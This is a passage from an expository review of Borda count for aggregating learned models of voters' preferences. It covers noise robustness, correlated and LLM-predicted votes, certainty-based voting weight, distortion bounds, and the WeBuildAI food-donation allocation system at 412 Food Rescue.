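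When all voters came from the same side (p = 1), there were no reversals for φ up to 0.3. At φ = 0.4, the error rate stayed below 1%, even for the closest pairs. At φ = 0.9, the closest pairs reversed about 40% of the time. At every noise level, the error rate fell quickly as the score gap grew. Reversals were rare in most simulations even at gaps where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The results for low noise are partly due to the design, because Kahng and colleagues used the same φ for the differences among the voters and for the prediction errors. With p = 1 and a small φ, the voters nearly agree, which makes them easy to predict. When the electorate was evenly split between the two opposite rankings, the closest pairs changed places about 40% of the time even at φ = 0.4.

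Kahng and colleagues conclude that the probability of a mistake depends on the difference in scores, not on how the true rankings came about. This is compatible with the figures for the split electorate if many of its pairs were nearly tied. Each group of pairs spans a full point of average score, so a pair that differs by 0.05 points is grouped with one that differs by 0.95. The simulations cover only Borda count, so they show that it works well under this type of noise, but not how much better it works than Copeland's or Kemeny's rule.

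### What happens when errors are unequal or shared

The exact shape of the Mallows model probably matters least. In practice, a system ranks the options by sorting their fitted utilities, so one wrong weight moves many options at once. If the model overestimates how much a voter cares about distance, every nearby recipient rises, some by many places. The Mallows model makes such moves very unlikely.

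Borda count can tolerate long moves if the errors are independent across voters. The difference between two options' scores from one ballot always lies between −(m − 1) and m − 1, where m is the number of options. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities, an expected lead of t points per voter on the predicted votes turns into a deficit with probability at most

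exp(−nt² / (2(m − 1)²)).

For 100 voters, 40 options and an expected lead of 15 points, this is less than 0.1%, whatever the shape of the noise. But the bound requires that the option leading on the true votes also leads in expectation on the predicted votes, and that the errors are independent.

The first requirement can fail if the system predicts some voters less accurately than others. Suppose 55% of voters prefer a to b, and the system predicts their votes with 70% accuracy and the other voters' with 95% accuracy. The predicted support for a is 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 41%, so b wins. Theorem 1 assumes the same φ for everyone. Its proof still works when φ varies if we use the worst-predicted voter's value, but the guarantee then covers only larger score gaps. Unequal accuracy in effect gives voters unequal influence, which the next section examines.

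The first requirement also fails if all the models make the same mistake. Suppose every voter in a TM model prefers a to b by a utility gap of 0.3, which means 62% support for a. If 0.5 of a's utility comes from a feature that the designers left out, the models estimate a gap of −0.2 and predict 42% support. Fitting a separate model to each voter or recruiting more voters doesn't help, because every model lacks the same feature.

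Weaker dependence does damage too. If the errors of any two voters have a correlation of ρ and each error has variance v, the variance of the average error is

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With 100 voters, the variance of the average error falls from v to v/100 if the errors are independent, but only to about v/17 if they have a pairwise correlation of 0.05. At that correlation, no number of voters can reduce the variance below v/20, the level that 20 voters with independent errors would reach.

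*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar limit for AI systems that vote on whether to approve something. As the committee grows, the majority's error rate falls exponentially to zero if the systems' errors are independent, but some error always remains if they are correlated. According to its formula, an infinitely large committee of systems that are each right 90% of the time is still wrong 3.5% of the time when the correlation in their underlying judgements is 0.5. The committee's question has a correct answer, whereas voters can legitimately disagree, but shared errors add up in the same way in both cases.

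How much error the voters' models share depends on how designers build them. Models fitted separately by maximum likelihood share only their features and form. Hierarchical estimation also pulls the estimates for all voters with few answers towards the same group mean, so an error in that mean affects all of them. Sharing is greatest when a single model predicts everybody's votes.

### Votes predicted by language models

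Several research groups now use large language models to predict votes. They give the model details about a person, such as age, education and political views, and ask it to choose as that person would. This method needs few or no answers from the voter, but one model makes all the predictions.

Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, comes closest to testing Borda count. The data are 8,719 choices that 267 people made between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on half of the participants and used them to predict the other half's choices from descriptions of those participants' demographics. The best model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others were right about 70%.

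The study then ranked all 67 proposals by the share of their comparisons that they won, which gives the same order as Borda count if every pair appears equally often. Scores from a random 5% of the participants were a poor match for the scores from all 267, with an R² of about 30%. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants improved the match substantially. Predictions that are wrong about a quarter of the time can therefore improve collective scores when the alternative is a very small sample. The study doesn't compare this scoring method with other voting rules.

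All six language models, however, predicted the votes of liberals more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and the votes of people with a college education more accurately than those of people without one. These gaps remained after Gudiño-Rosero retrained the models on equal numbers from the groups being compared, so the larger number of liberals in the sample doesn't fully explain them.

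In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) compared voting rules, using six language models to imitate more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections. The elections were based on data from three US presidential elections and a participatory budgeting vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents decided which local projects to fund. The researchers measured agreement as the share of pairs of options that the predicted and real choices ranked in the same order. For individual voters, agreement averaged 84.5% in the US elections, which had two candidates. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, it averaged only 5.7% in the actual vote and 28% in a survey held before it.

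The collective results in Aarau agreed much better than the individual ballots, and the voting rule made a large difference. The usual rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Majumdar and colleagues also tested two proportional rules, Phragmén's rule and the method of equal shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget for projects they voted for. Agreement under the proportional rules averaged 69.9%, 31.6% higher than under the usual rule. Equal shares funds more projects, which makes agreement easier, but its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners.

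This supports the idea that prediction errors affect some rules less than others, but Borda count was not among the rules tested. Majumdar and colleagues' explanation is that cheap projects need so few supporters under equal shares that they win with almost any set of ballots. In Aarau, 84% of the winners stayed the same even when 80% of the voters abstained. High agreement therefore isn't always a merit, because a result that hardly depends on who votes will also hardly depend on how well a system predicts the votes.

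*LLM Voting* (2024), an earlier experiment that did include Borda count, compared people's votes on budget projects with those of language models and found that the models' choices were less diverse. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024), which summarises the experiment, reports that it had 180 human participants and that the lack of diversity carried over to the collective result under some rules, including Borda count. The order of the options also influenced the models' votes. If all voters' models are given the options in the same order, they share this bias and Borda count adds it up. Designers can make the errors mostly independent by shuffling the list for each voter. Gudiño-Rosero dealt with the same problem by training the models on both orders of every pair.

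The clearest evidence of shared errors comes from *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026), in which two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B, predicted the votes of 10,912 survey respondents in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. For 2020, both models predicted about 85% of votes correctly, and their overall vote shares were off by only 3.1 and 1.4 percentage points. But across the three elections, Claude underestimated the Democratic share among men by 8.5 to 10.6 points and overestimated it among women by 3.3 to 8.6 points.

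For 2020, Claude's predictions made the difference between men's and women's votes 3.6 times as large as it really was, and Llama's made it 2.3 times as large. Independent errors would have shrunk the difference instead. If a system gets 15% of votes wrong at random, the predicted difference falls to 70% of its true size. The models apparently rely too heavily on what they associate with a voter's gender, so they make the same mistake for many voters at once.

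A Mallows draw would also differ each time, so repeating each voter's prediction and combining the results would improve accuracy. Qi and colleagues tried this with five runs per voter. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of respondents, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. The largest error for any racial or ethnic group didn't change significantly. Repetition removes randomness in a model's output, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

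The errors for men and women partly cancelled out in Claude's national totals, which were never off by more than 3.1 points. This won't happen in an electorate made up mostly of one group, such as a profession with few women, and it doesn't always happen nationally. In 2012, Llama's estimate of the overall Democratic share was 8.3 points too low. An error like that would turn a Democratic victory with 58% of the vote into a defeat. Borda count would not have helped, because with two candidates it chooses the same winner as majority rule.

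Changing the information in the prompt helped more than repetition did. When Qi and colleagues left gender out of the descriptions, the largest error for a gender group in 2020 fell by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama, without a significant loss of individual accuracy. Leaving out education reduced Claude's largest error for an education group by 64%. But leaving out race increased the average error for racial groups by more than 40% in both models. Instructing Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial or ethnic community roughly doubled the largest error in 2020, from 12.4 to 25.8 points for Native American voters, although this group had only 89 respondents.

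The voter's own opinions seem to be more useful than such labels. Majumdar and colleagues found that agreement with the real votes fell most, by 18.1%, when they removed the voter's favoured kinds of project from the prompt. The models of Noothigattu and colleagues and Kahng and colleagues use each voter's own choices, so their predictions are less likely to reflect a stereotype. Missing features can still cause errors that are shared across voters. Designers can look for such errors by holding back some of the voters' answers and comparing predicted with actual support for each type of option within each group of voters.

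## How a model's certainty about a voter becomes voting weight

The mean profile gives every voter's predicted ranking distribution the same weight, which Noothigattu and colleagues describe as "giving equal importance to each voter". But voters don't have equal influence on the Borda scores. A voter whose predicted choices are all close to 50/50 adds nearly the same number of points to every option, while one whose choices the model predicts with near certainty adds many more points to some options than to others.

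### What one voter adds to a lead

Let P_i(a over b) be the probability that voter i's model ranks a above b. The voter's contribution to a's lead over b in Borda points is

P_i(a over b) − P_i(b over a) + Σ_c [P_i(a over c) − P_i(b over c)],

where c runs over the other options. This is the expected number of places by which the voter ranks a above b, and it is negative if b is expected to come higher. Averaging the contributions of all voters gives a's lead per voter. Noothigattu and colleagues don't state this formula or discuss its consequences. It follows from the definition of Borda count, and the worked examples below are likewise calculations, not published results.

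If β_i is zero, every probability is one half and the contribution is zero. As β_i grows longer without changing direction, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, and the contribution approaches the number of places separating a and b in the voter's most probable ranking. Suppose a voter ranks three options in the order a, c, b, with utility gaps of 0.5 between neighbours. The table shows the effect of multiplying all the voter's weights by the same number.

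| Weights multiplied by | Contribution to a's lead in the mean profile | Utility gap that enters the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 |

In the mean profile, voter i's contribution never exceeds two places, but in the averaged model it keeps growing with the length of β_i. When the utility gaps are small, the contribution in the mean profile is about 0.4m times the gap, where m is the number of options. Borda count then ranks the options almost as the averaged model does, by the sum of the voters' fitted utilities.

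With two options, a and b, each voter contributes 2Φ(g) − 1 to a's lead over b, where g is the voter's utility gap in favour of a. Suppose three voters have gaps of −0.3, −0.3 and 2. The first two lean towards b, but their models predict that they would choose a 38% of the time, while the third would choose a 98% of the time. The mean is 58%, so a wins. The third voter adds 0.95 to a's lead and each of the others subtracts only 0.24, so one voter like the third can outweigh four like the others.

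| Certain voter's gap | Voters with a gap of −0.3 outweighed in the mean profile | Outweighed in the averaged model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 4 | 66 |

The averaged model also picks a here, so both methods can choose the same winner against the preference of most voters. The mean profile limits each voter to one full vote, but it doesn't limit how many hesitant voters that vote can outweigh. If the others each had a gap of only −0.05, one completely certain voter would outweigh 19 of them.

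With more than two options, greater certainty doesn't always give a voter more influence on every pair. Suppose a voter's model puts 18 of 20 options at the same utility, a two units lower, and b one unit below a. The voter contributes 1.07 to a's lead over b. Halving all the model's weights raises this to 2.04, because a's chance of beating each of the 18 rises more than b's does. A completely certain voter always ranks a and b in the last two places, so contributes exactly 1. But if all the other options lie between a and b, every term in the formula grows with the length of β_i.

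### Where a model's certainty comes from

A long β_i can reflect a firm preference or consistent answering, and the comparisons can't distinguish the two. Consistency depends on how a person decides. Someone who weighs numbers against age and legality will face closer choices, and contradict themselves more often, than someone who always saves the larger group. The earlier kidney study by Keswani and colleagues fits this pattern, since its more stable participants tended to use fewer features in later sessions. Weighting by certainty therefore tends to favour voters who follow simple rules.

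The number of answers and the estimation method also matter. Suppose the model has one feature, the number of lives saved, and the options in every question differ by one life. The table gives a voter's contribution to a decision between two options that also differ by one life. The penalised estimates assume a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Answers that favour the extra life | Unpenalised fit | Penalised fit |
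|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 14 of 14 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

A voter with a perfectly consistent record has separable data, so the unpenalised weight grows without limit and the voter's contribution approaches 1. A person who answered a single question therefore has more influence than a person who chose the extra life 90 times out of 100, although the designers know far more about the second person. The penalty reverses this order, but it also gives a person who stops after one question less than half a vote, even if their preference is as firm as anyone's.

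Most Moral Machine voters probably have separable data too. If the software let their weight vectors grow very long, each voter would have close to a full vote in the mean profile, even though many different weight vectors fit their answers.

Hierarchical estimation pulls a voter's weights towards the group's mean instead of towards zero. If the group has a clear preference, a voter who answered almost no questions keeps their influence, but most of it supports the group's average view.

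### A divided ballot can mean two things

Whether unequal influence is a mistake depends on what the probabilities mean. Suppose the models predict that each of 100 voters prefers *a* with probability 0.6, and that each of 60 others prefers *b* with probability 0.95. Counting each voter for their more likely choice makes *a* win 100 to 60, but adding up the probabilities makes *b* win 97 to 63.

If 0.6 reflects the designers' uncertainty about a settled preference, the second count is better. About 40 of the 100 voters prefer b, but the designers don't know which ones. The sum of the probabilities is then the expected number of voters who prefer each option, and no other estimate of that number has a smaller expected squared error. This is the statistical reason to give uncertain predictions less influence.

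But 0.6 could also mean that each of the 100 voters slightly prefers a and answers b 40% of the time. In that case a majority does prefer a, and adding up the probabilities counts each voter's lapses as votes for b.

The TM model that Noothigattu and colleagues fit predicts how often a voter would give each answer, assuming the estimated β_i is exactly right. Its probabilities therefore leave out the uncertainty that comes from having few answers, and include the noise that would remain even if the designers knew β_i perfectly. This means a ranking's probability does not measure confidence about the voter's preferences, although Noothigattu and colleagues interpret it that way.

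*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the model as input. This includes both differences between people and one person's random errors. Separate models for each voter can distinguish the two, unlike pooled data, but Borda count on the mean profile adds up the same numbers in both cases.

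### Ways to make the votes more equal

The simplest remedy is to replace each voter's distribution with its most probable ranking. In a TM or PL model, this means sorting the options by their fitted utilities. Each voter then contributes the full number of places between a and b. In the example with gaps of −0.3, −0.3 and 2, b wins by two votes to one.

Rounding gives a tiny difference in fitted utility the same weight as a large one, so the least reliable predictions have as much influence as the most reliable. Suppose the estimated gap is 0.05 in favour of a, with a standard error of 0.3. There is about a 43% chance that the voter prefers b, but the ballot counts as a full vote for a. In the mean profile, the same estimate would make a net contribution of only 0.04 to a.

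Halpern and colleagues report that many developers of language models also round pooled data, replacing the share of annotators who prefer each answer with a majority label before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. This changes the aggregation rule from Borda count to Copeland's rule, because a 51% majority now counts as much as a unanimous one. Rounding each voter's ballot before adding the ballots up still gives a Borda count, because the sizes of the majorities among voters remain.

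Designers could instead give every β_i the same length L, as Feffer and colleagues and Baharav and colleagues do when they combine weight vectors. Voters can still be more certain about some decisions than others, because the utility gap also depends on the direction of β_i. Suppose options a and b differ by one unit in a single feature. A voter who cares only about that feature has a gap of L in favour of a, and two voters who care mostly about other features have gaps of −0.3L each. With L = 1, the first voter adds 0.68 to a's total and the other two subtract 0.47 together, so a wins. With L = 4, the first voter adds 1.00 and the other two subtract 1.54, so b wins.

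The designers' choice of L can therefore decide the outcome. As L approaches zero, Borda count gives the same ranking as the model obtained by averaging the equal-length vectors. As L grows, it approaches a Borda count of each model's most probable ranking. Normalisation, like a penalty, depends on the units of the features. A person who answers at random usually has a short fitted vector with a meaningless direction, and normalisation stretches it to length L.

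Posterior averaging deals directly with the uncertainty about β_i. Suppose that, given the voter's answers and a prior, β_i is approximately normal with mean b_i and covariance matrix S_i. If D is the difference between the features of a and b, the utility gap has mean b_i·D and variance v = DᵀS_iD. The probability that the voter answers a is

Φ(b_i·D / √(1 + v)),

and the probability that the voter's underlying utility is higher for a is

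Φ(b_i·D / √v).

The 1 in the first formula is the variance of the noise in a single answer. The table shows both probabilities for an estimated gap of 0.3.

| Standard deviation of the gap, √v | Probability of answering a | Probability of preferring a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 99.9% |

Averaging the predicted answers reduces the influence of voters we know little about, but a nearly indifferent voter gets only a small vote, however many questions they answer. If designers instead use the probability that a voter prefers a, each voter's influence approaches a full vote as the estimates improve. In the example with gaps of −0.3, −0.3 and 2, this method picks b once each gap's standard deviation falls below about 0.44.

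This method seems to come closest to giving each voter an equal vote while still accounting for missing information. However, with 23 features, the designers have to store 276 variances and covariances for each voter in addition to the weights, and they have to choose a prior. The probabilities also depend on the model being right. If the designers left out an important feature, more answers make v small without correcting the estimate, and the voter gets a full vote for the wrong option.

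### Certainty as a sign of intensity

The main moral argument for weighting by certainty is that people waver less when they care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a company that uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which helps the majority slightly and harms low-income students badly.

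A Borda count can't show that a minority has more at stake if everyone reports their preference without error, but it can if the answers are noisy. Suppose 80% of customers prefer other content by a utility gap of 0.1, and 20% prefer information about the grant by a gap of 2. The majority's answers are nearly random, so the information about the grant gets 56% support in the mean profile. If each customer's most probable ranking were counted instead, it would lose by four to one.

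Borda count can register intensity only up to a point, because an option can earn at most one point per voter against each rival, however strongly the voter prefers it. Even a mild preference earns it some points. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and they note the classic objection that this favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

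### How much welfare the limit can cost

Two recent papers measure how far the winner can fall short of the option with the highest total utility. Both assume that each voter's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that voters produce rankings from a PL model with strengths e^(λu), where λ is the same for everybody. **Distortion** is the worst possible ratio of the best option's average utility to the winner's. A distortion of 2 means the winner always has at least half the best option's average utility.

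*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* proves that, in a large electorate, Borda count's distortion is at most

λ(1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ)),

however many options there are. *Distortion of AI Alignment* had earlier proved a limit equal to the square of half this expression. The older limit is lower when λ is below about 3.8, and the newer one is lower above that. With two options, half the expression is enough. The table uses the lower of the two general limits.

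| λ | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Limit with two options | Limit for Borda count with any number of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.00 |

*Distortion of AI Alignment* also shows that Borda count's distortion is close to λ when λ is large, so the newer limit can't be improved much in that range. The loss grows with λ because sharper choices carry less information about intensity. A voter who chooses option *a* 99% of the time over a slightly worse option can't give it much more support against a far worse one.

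A two-option example with λ = 5 comes close to the worst case. For 11% of voters, a has utility 1 and b has utility 0. For the other 89%, b has utility 0.05 and a has utility 0. Each minority voter adds 0.99 to a's lead and each majority voter subtracts 0.12, so a minority voter has only about eight times the influence of a majority voter despite caring 20 times as much about the outcome. As a result, b wins with 50.1% of the vote, even though a's average utility is roughly 2.5 times as high (0.11 versus about 0.045).

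The averaged model would pick a in this example. If λ is the same for everybody and the designers know each voter's PL parameters exactly, averaging the parameters always finds the option with the highest average utility. *Distortion of AI Alignment* makes the related point that many repeated comparisons by one person would reveal the differences between that person's utilities. But this can take many repetitions. With λ = 5, a voter with a utility gap of 1 between two options picks the one they like less about once in 150 answers, and a voter with a gap of 0.8 does so about once in 56. A few dozen questions can't reliably distinguish these voters. The averaged model gives the first voter 25% more influence than the second, so it depends on differences that are hard to estimate, whereas the mean profile gives them almost equal votes (0.99 and 0.96).

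Replacing each ballot with its most probable ranking removes the guarantee, because it corresponds to an infinite λ. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* notes that Borda count has unlimited distortion when voters rank the options strictly by utility. For example, if 51% of voters prefer b by a utility gap of 0.001 and 49% prefer a by a gap of 1, b wins although its average utility is nearly a thousand times lower than a's.

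These limits support Borda count over plurality, but not over Copeland's rule, for which the newer paper proves the same upper limit. Plurality can do much worse because similar options split the first-place votes. With λ = 5 and 100 options, plurality's distortion can be about 49 or higher, compared with at most 5.07 for Borda count.

The results also depend on measuring loss as a ratio. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* acknowledges that this does not match its model of voters, who respond to differences in utility. Two options with average utilities of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by a factor of two, but hardly any voter would notice the difference, and choosing the worse one lowers average utility by only 0.01.

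A more serious problem for learned models is the assumption that everyone has the same λ. Suppose 55% of voters have utility 0.02 for b and 0 for a, while the other 45% have utility 1 for a and 0 for b. If λ is 5 for everyone, b gets 29% of the vote and a wins. If λ is instead 500 for the first group because its members follow a simple rule, b wins with 55%, although a's average utility is 41 times b's. A model's certainty about a voter is evidence of how much the voter cares only to the extent that people who care equally also answer equally consistently.

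### Equal votes and extreme answers

Even if certainty measured intensity of preference perfectly, designers might not want to weight votes by it. Elections usually give a person who barely prefers one candidate the same vote as a passionate supporter. Someone who finds a moral dilemma difficult may have thought about it more carefully than someone who answers at once, and it is hard to justify giving the more hesitant person a quarter of a vote. Designers who want intensity to count can ask people about it directly, though people may exaggerate those answers too.

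Voters can already exaggerate with pairwise comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to misreport their preferences when a system combines them by Borda count. A voter with a utility gap of 0.3 would honestly choose option a 62% of the time. By choosing it every time, the voter can raise their contribution in a two-option decision from 0.24 to nearly 1. Unlike the strategies that Feffer and colleagues study, this strategy requires no knowledge of how other people will vote.

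*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that people who understand the aggregation rule can influence the outcome through the comparisons they choose to provide. With a penalised fit, a consistent voter gains influence by answering more questions, as in the earlier rise from 0.75 with five answers to 0.98 with 100. Designers can reduce this advantage by choosing the questions themselves and giving everyone the same number.

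Using each model's most probable ranking removes the reward for pretending to be certain, because only the order of the fitted utilities matters. But voters can still gain by ranking a strong rival last, as in ordinary Borda count. A voter whose favourite is a and who fears that b will win can answer as if b were the worst option, which improves a's score relative to b's by one point for each place b drops.

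## Borda count in use: allocating food donations

Kahng and colleagues developed their theory while working with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call the charity when they have food about to expire. A dispatcher picks a recipient, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe in *WeBuildAI* how they designed a system to recommend recipients.

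On a busy day, each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose the most convenient recipient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more evenly, but many donors are in wealthier areas, so the recipients with the greatest need can be further away. Its staff weren't sure how much extra driving a more even spread would justify.

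### From 23 participants to 23 models

The researchers recruited the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight staff members of recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how food rescue works. Staff of the recipient organisations represented them instead.

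Participants compared pairs of hypothetical recipients described by seven features: travel time from the donor, number of clients, access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood, its median income, its poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, and number of donations in the past three months. Each question also specified whether the food was common, such as bread, or less common, such as meat. The researchers drew these features from earlier interviews with the charity's stakeholders. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have hinted at the clients' race, gender or age.

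All participants answered 40 to 50 random questions in a one-hour session. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 to update their models. Kahng and colleagues' figure of roughly 100 comparisons per voter is therefore about right for these 13, but the other ten models had only about half as much data.

Lee and colleagues fitted a TM model with linear utilities to each participant's answers. They also tried more flexible models. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a linear model can't represent. Adding squared features let the model represent this preference but slightly reduced overall accuracy, probably because it had more weights to estimate from the same answers.

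Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to features. The researchers tested both kinds of model on 50 new comparisons per person. The table shows each group's average share of correct predictions, calculated from the 14 individual results in the paper.

| Group | People tested | Learned model | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 2 | 92% | 77% |
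| Recipient organisations | 5 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 5 | 77% | 82% |
| Donors | 2 | 82% | 68% |
| All | 14 | 83% | 78% |

The learned models' average accuracy of 83% is lower than the 90% or so that Kahng and colleagues use. Accuracy also varied widely. One volunteer's learned model got only 56% of the answers right, hardly better than a coin toss, while the same person's hand-written rule got 80%. Such differences in accuracy between models can distort the result even if the errors are independent (see the section on robustness).

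Each of the 15 participants then chose the model that would represent them, without being told which was which. Ten picked the learned model and five the hand-written rule, so the final electorate apparently had 18 learned models and five hand-written ones. One participant picked his own rule although the learned model predicted his answers better (90% against 76%). He thought a policy should come from principles rather than individual cases.

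The two methods could also bring out different preferences in the same person. One employee's hand-written rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, but her pairwise answers favoured short trips, because the questions reminded her of day-to-day operations. She eventually chose the learned model because she found it more realistic. The accuracy test can't show which model represents someone's considered view, because it uses the same kind of question as the training data.

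### Why the models stay separate

Each model ranks every available recipient, and Borda count combines the rankings. With 23 models and 380 recipients, the system calculates at most about 8,700 utilities per donation. It took five seconds on average to make recommendations. That would be far too slow for a car with failed brakes, but it is fast enough for a dispatcher, so the designers did not need to merge the models, which may reduce accuracy.

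Merging would have hidden disagreements. Some participants wanted to favour large organisations and others small ones, so averaging would have partly cancelled out their weights on size. The employees gave much more weight to travel time and the last donation than to anything else, while the other groups spread their weights more evenly.

Lee and colleagues chose Borda count because it is fairly simple and because of the robustness theorem of Kahng and colleagues. In their version, each model casts one complete ranking instead of a set of probabilities, so a participant whose answers are more consistent doesn't get extra influence.

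Stability is also not guaranteed when the models are kept separate, so the winner can depend on whether closed organisations are removed before or after the count.

### Giving some groups more votes

All but one participant thought a group's voting power should depend on its role. The researchers asked them to divide the votes among the four groups and averaged their answers. Employees got the largest share because participants thought employees knew the whole operation best. Donors got the smallest, since their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises, and the donors themselves agreed with this.

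| Group | Share of the vote | Members | Votes per member, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

The system divides each group's votes equally among its members and multiplies each member's Borda points by their number of votes. An employee's ranking therefore counts about five times as much as a recipient organisation member's. If every participant had one vote, the three employees would have had 13% of the total.

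The result is easiest to see in terms of average positions. If there are m recipients, r_g(x) is the average position of recipient x among the members of group g, and w_g is the group's share of the vote, then x's average Borda score per vote is

m − Σ_g w_g r_g(x).

Here is an invented example with 300 recipients, in which the weights change the winner.

| | Employees | Recipient organisations | Volunteers | Donors | Weighted average | Average with one vote each |
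|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of A | 10 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 26.5 | 38.7 |
| Average position of B | 40 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 30.2 | 23.9 |

A lower number is better, so B wins without the weights. A wins with them, even though three of the four groups rank B above A.

In a choice between two recipients, the employees would need the support of at least one other group to win. With hundreds of recipients, they can sometimes win alone. If every employee ranks A 100 places above B and everyone else ranks B 80 places above A, A beats B, because 0.46 × 100 is more than 0.54 × 80.

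The weights also make prediction errors less likely to cancel out. If the models' errors are independent and have the same variance, a weighted average has as much error as an equally weighted average of 1/Σ w_i² voters, where w_i is voter i's share of the total weight. Here that number is about 12, roughly half the actual number of voters. The employees' models were unusually accurate in the test, which should offset some of the added error, but the test covered only two of the three.

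### What the dispatcher sees

The system shows the dispatcher the top twelve recipients and leaves the decision to them. It displays three kinds of explanation for each recipient:

- the Borda score compared with the highest possible score
- the average position that each stakeholder group gave the recipient
- any features on which the recipient is in the top 10%, such as a high poverty rate

Borda count suits the second kind of explanation well. Its formula uses only the group averages and the weights, so a dispatcher can see how much each group contributed to A's lead over B. This wouldn't work with Copeland's rule, because average positions don't show which recipients win their head-to-head contests.

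The other two explanations are less precise. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Borda score can indicate how much the participants agree, but very different votes can produce the same score. With 300 recipients, one that everybody ranks 31st gets about 90% of the maximum score, and so does one that 90% of the votes put first and 10% put last. The group averages reveal such disagreement only if it is between groups, so they would not show that some employees preferred mid-sized organisations and others preferred large ones.

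The highlighted features don't necessarily explain the votes either. The system highlights a high poverty rate whether or not poverty had much effect on the recipient's rank. Since most of the models are linear, the designers could instead have shown how much utility each feature added, although this wouldn't translate directly into Borda points.

Seven participants also wanted to see each group's first choice. These choices often missed the top twelve, as expected from a rule that favours broadly acceptable options.

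### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 donations the charity received between March and August 2018. For each donation, they excluded recipients that didn't take that type of food or weren't open for at least two hours before 6 pm. They then compared the system's choices with those of the human dispatchers.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
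| Most donations to any one recipient | 59 | 20 |
| Share received by the half that got the least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all. The algorithm distributed the food much more evenly and favoured somewhat poorer areas, yet the typical trip was slightly shorter. All the differences the researchers tested were statistically significant.

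Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so much of the improvement in evenness could come from breaking the dispatchers' habits. But the algorithm also favoured poorer areas, which random choice did not.

The test can't show how much of this is due to voting, because Lee and colleagues didn't compare Borda count with plurality, Copeland's rule, an averaged model or a single participant's model. Several of these alternatives might have given similar results, since in all the group models distance was among the top three factors and greater need counted in an organisation's favour. A more divided electorate would test the voting rule better, and Lee and colleagues say they are particularly interested in how the method would work with such a group.

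The simulation also assumed that the top recipient would take the food. In practice, nobody may answer the phone, or the organisation may have no space. Dispatchers could also pick a familiar recipient from the list of twelve, which might bring back some of the old inequality.

### Fairness and trust

In interviews, all the participants said the charity's interest in fairness and its openness to different groups had increased their trust in the algorithm and the organisation. Eight felt more positive or understanding towards the charity, in some cases because answering the questions had shown them how hard its decisions were. The employees had assumed volunteers cared mostly about short trips, but learned that some volunteers' models gave equal weight to the recipients' needs.

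One volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after seeing that its employees gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. She also wondered whether the others had put enough thought into their models, and was glad that a person would make the final decision. Most participants agreed with her about human oversight, since a dispatcher may know things that aren't in the data.

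Participants liked Borda count itself. Five appreciated that every organisation gets a score, and four associated the method with democracy, although the researchers had avoided that word when they explained it. But three said they struggled to think of an alternative, so the participants' approval shows that people can understand and accept Borda count but doesn't show that they prefer it to other rules.

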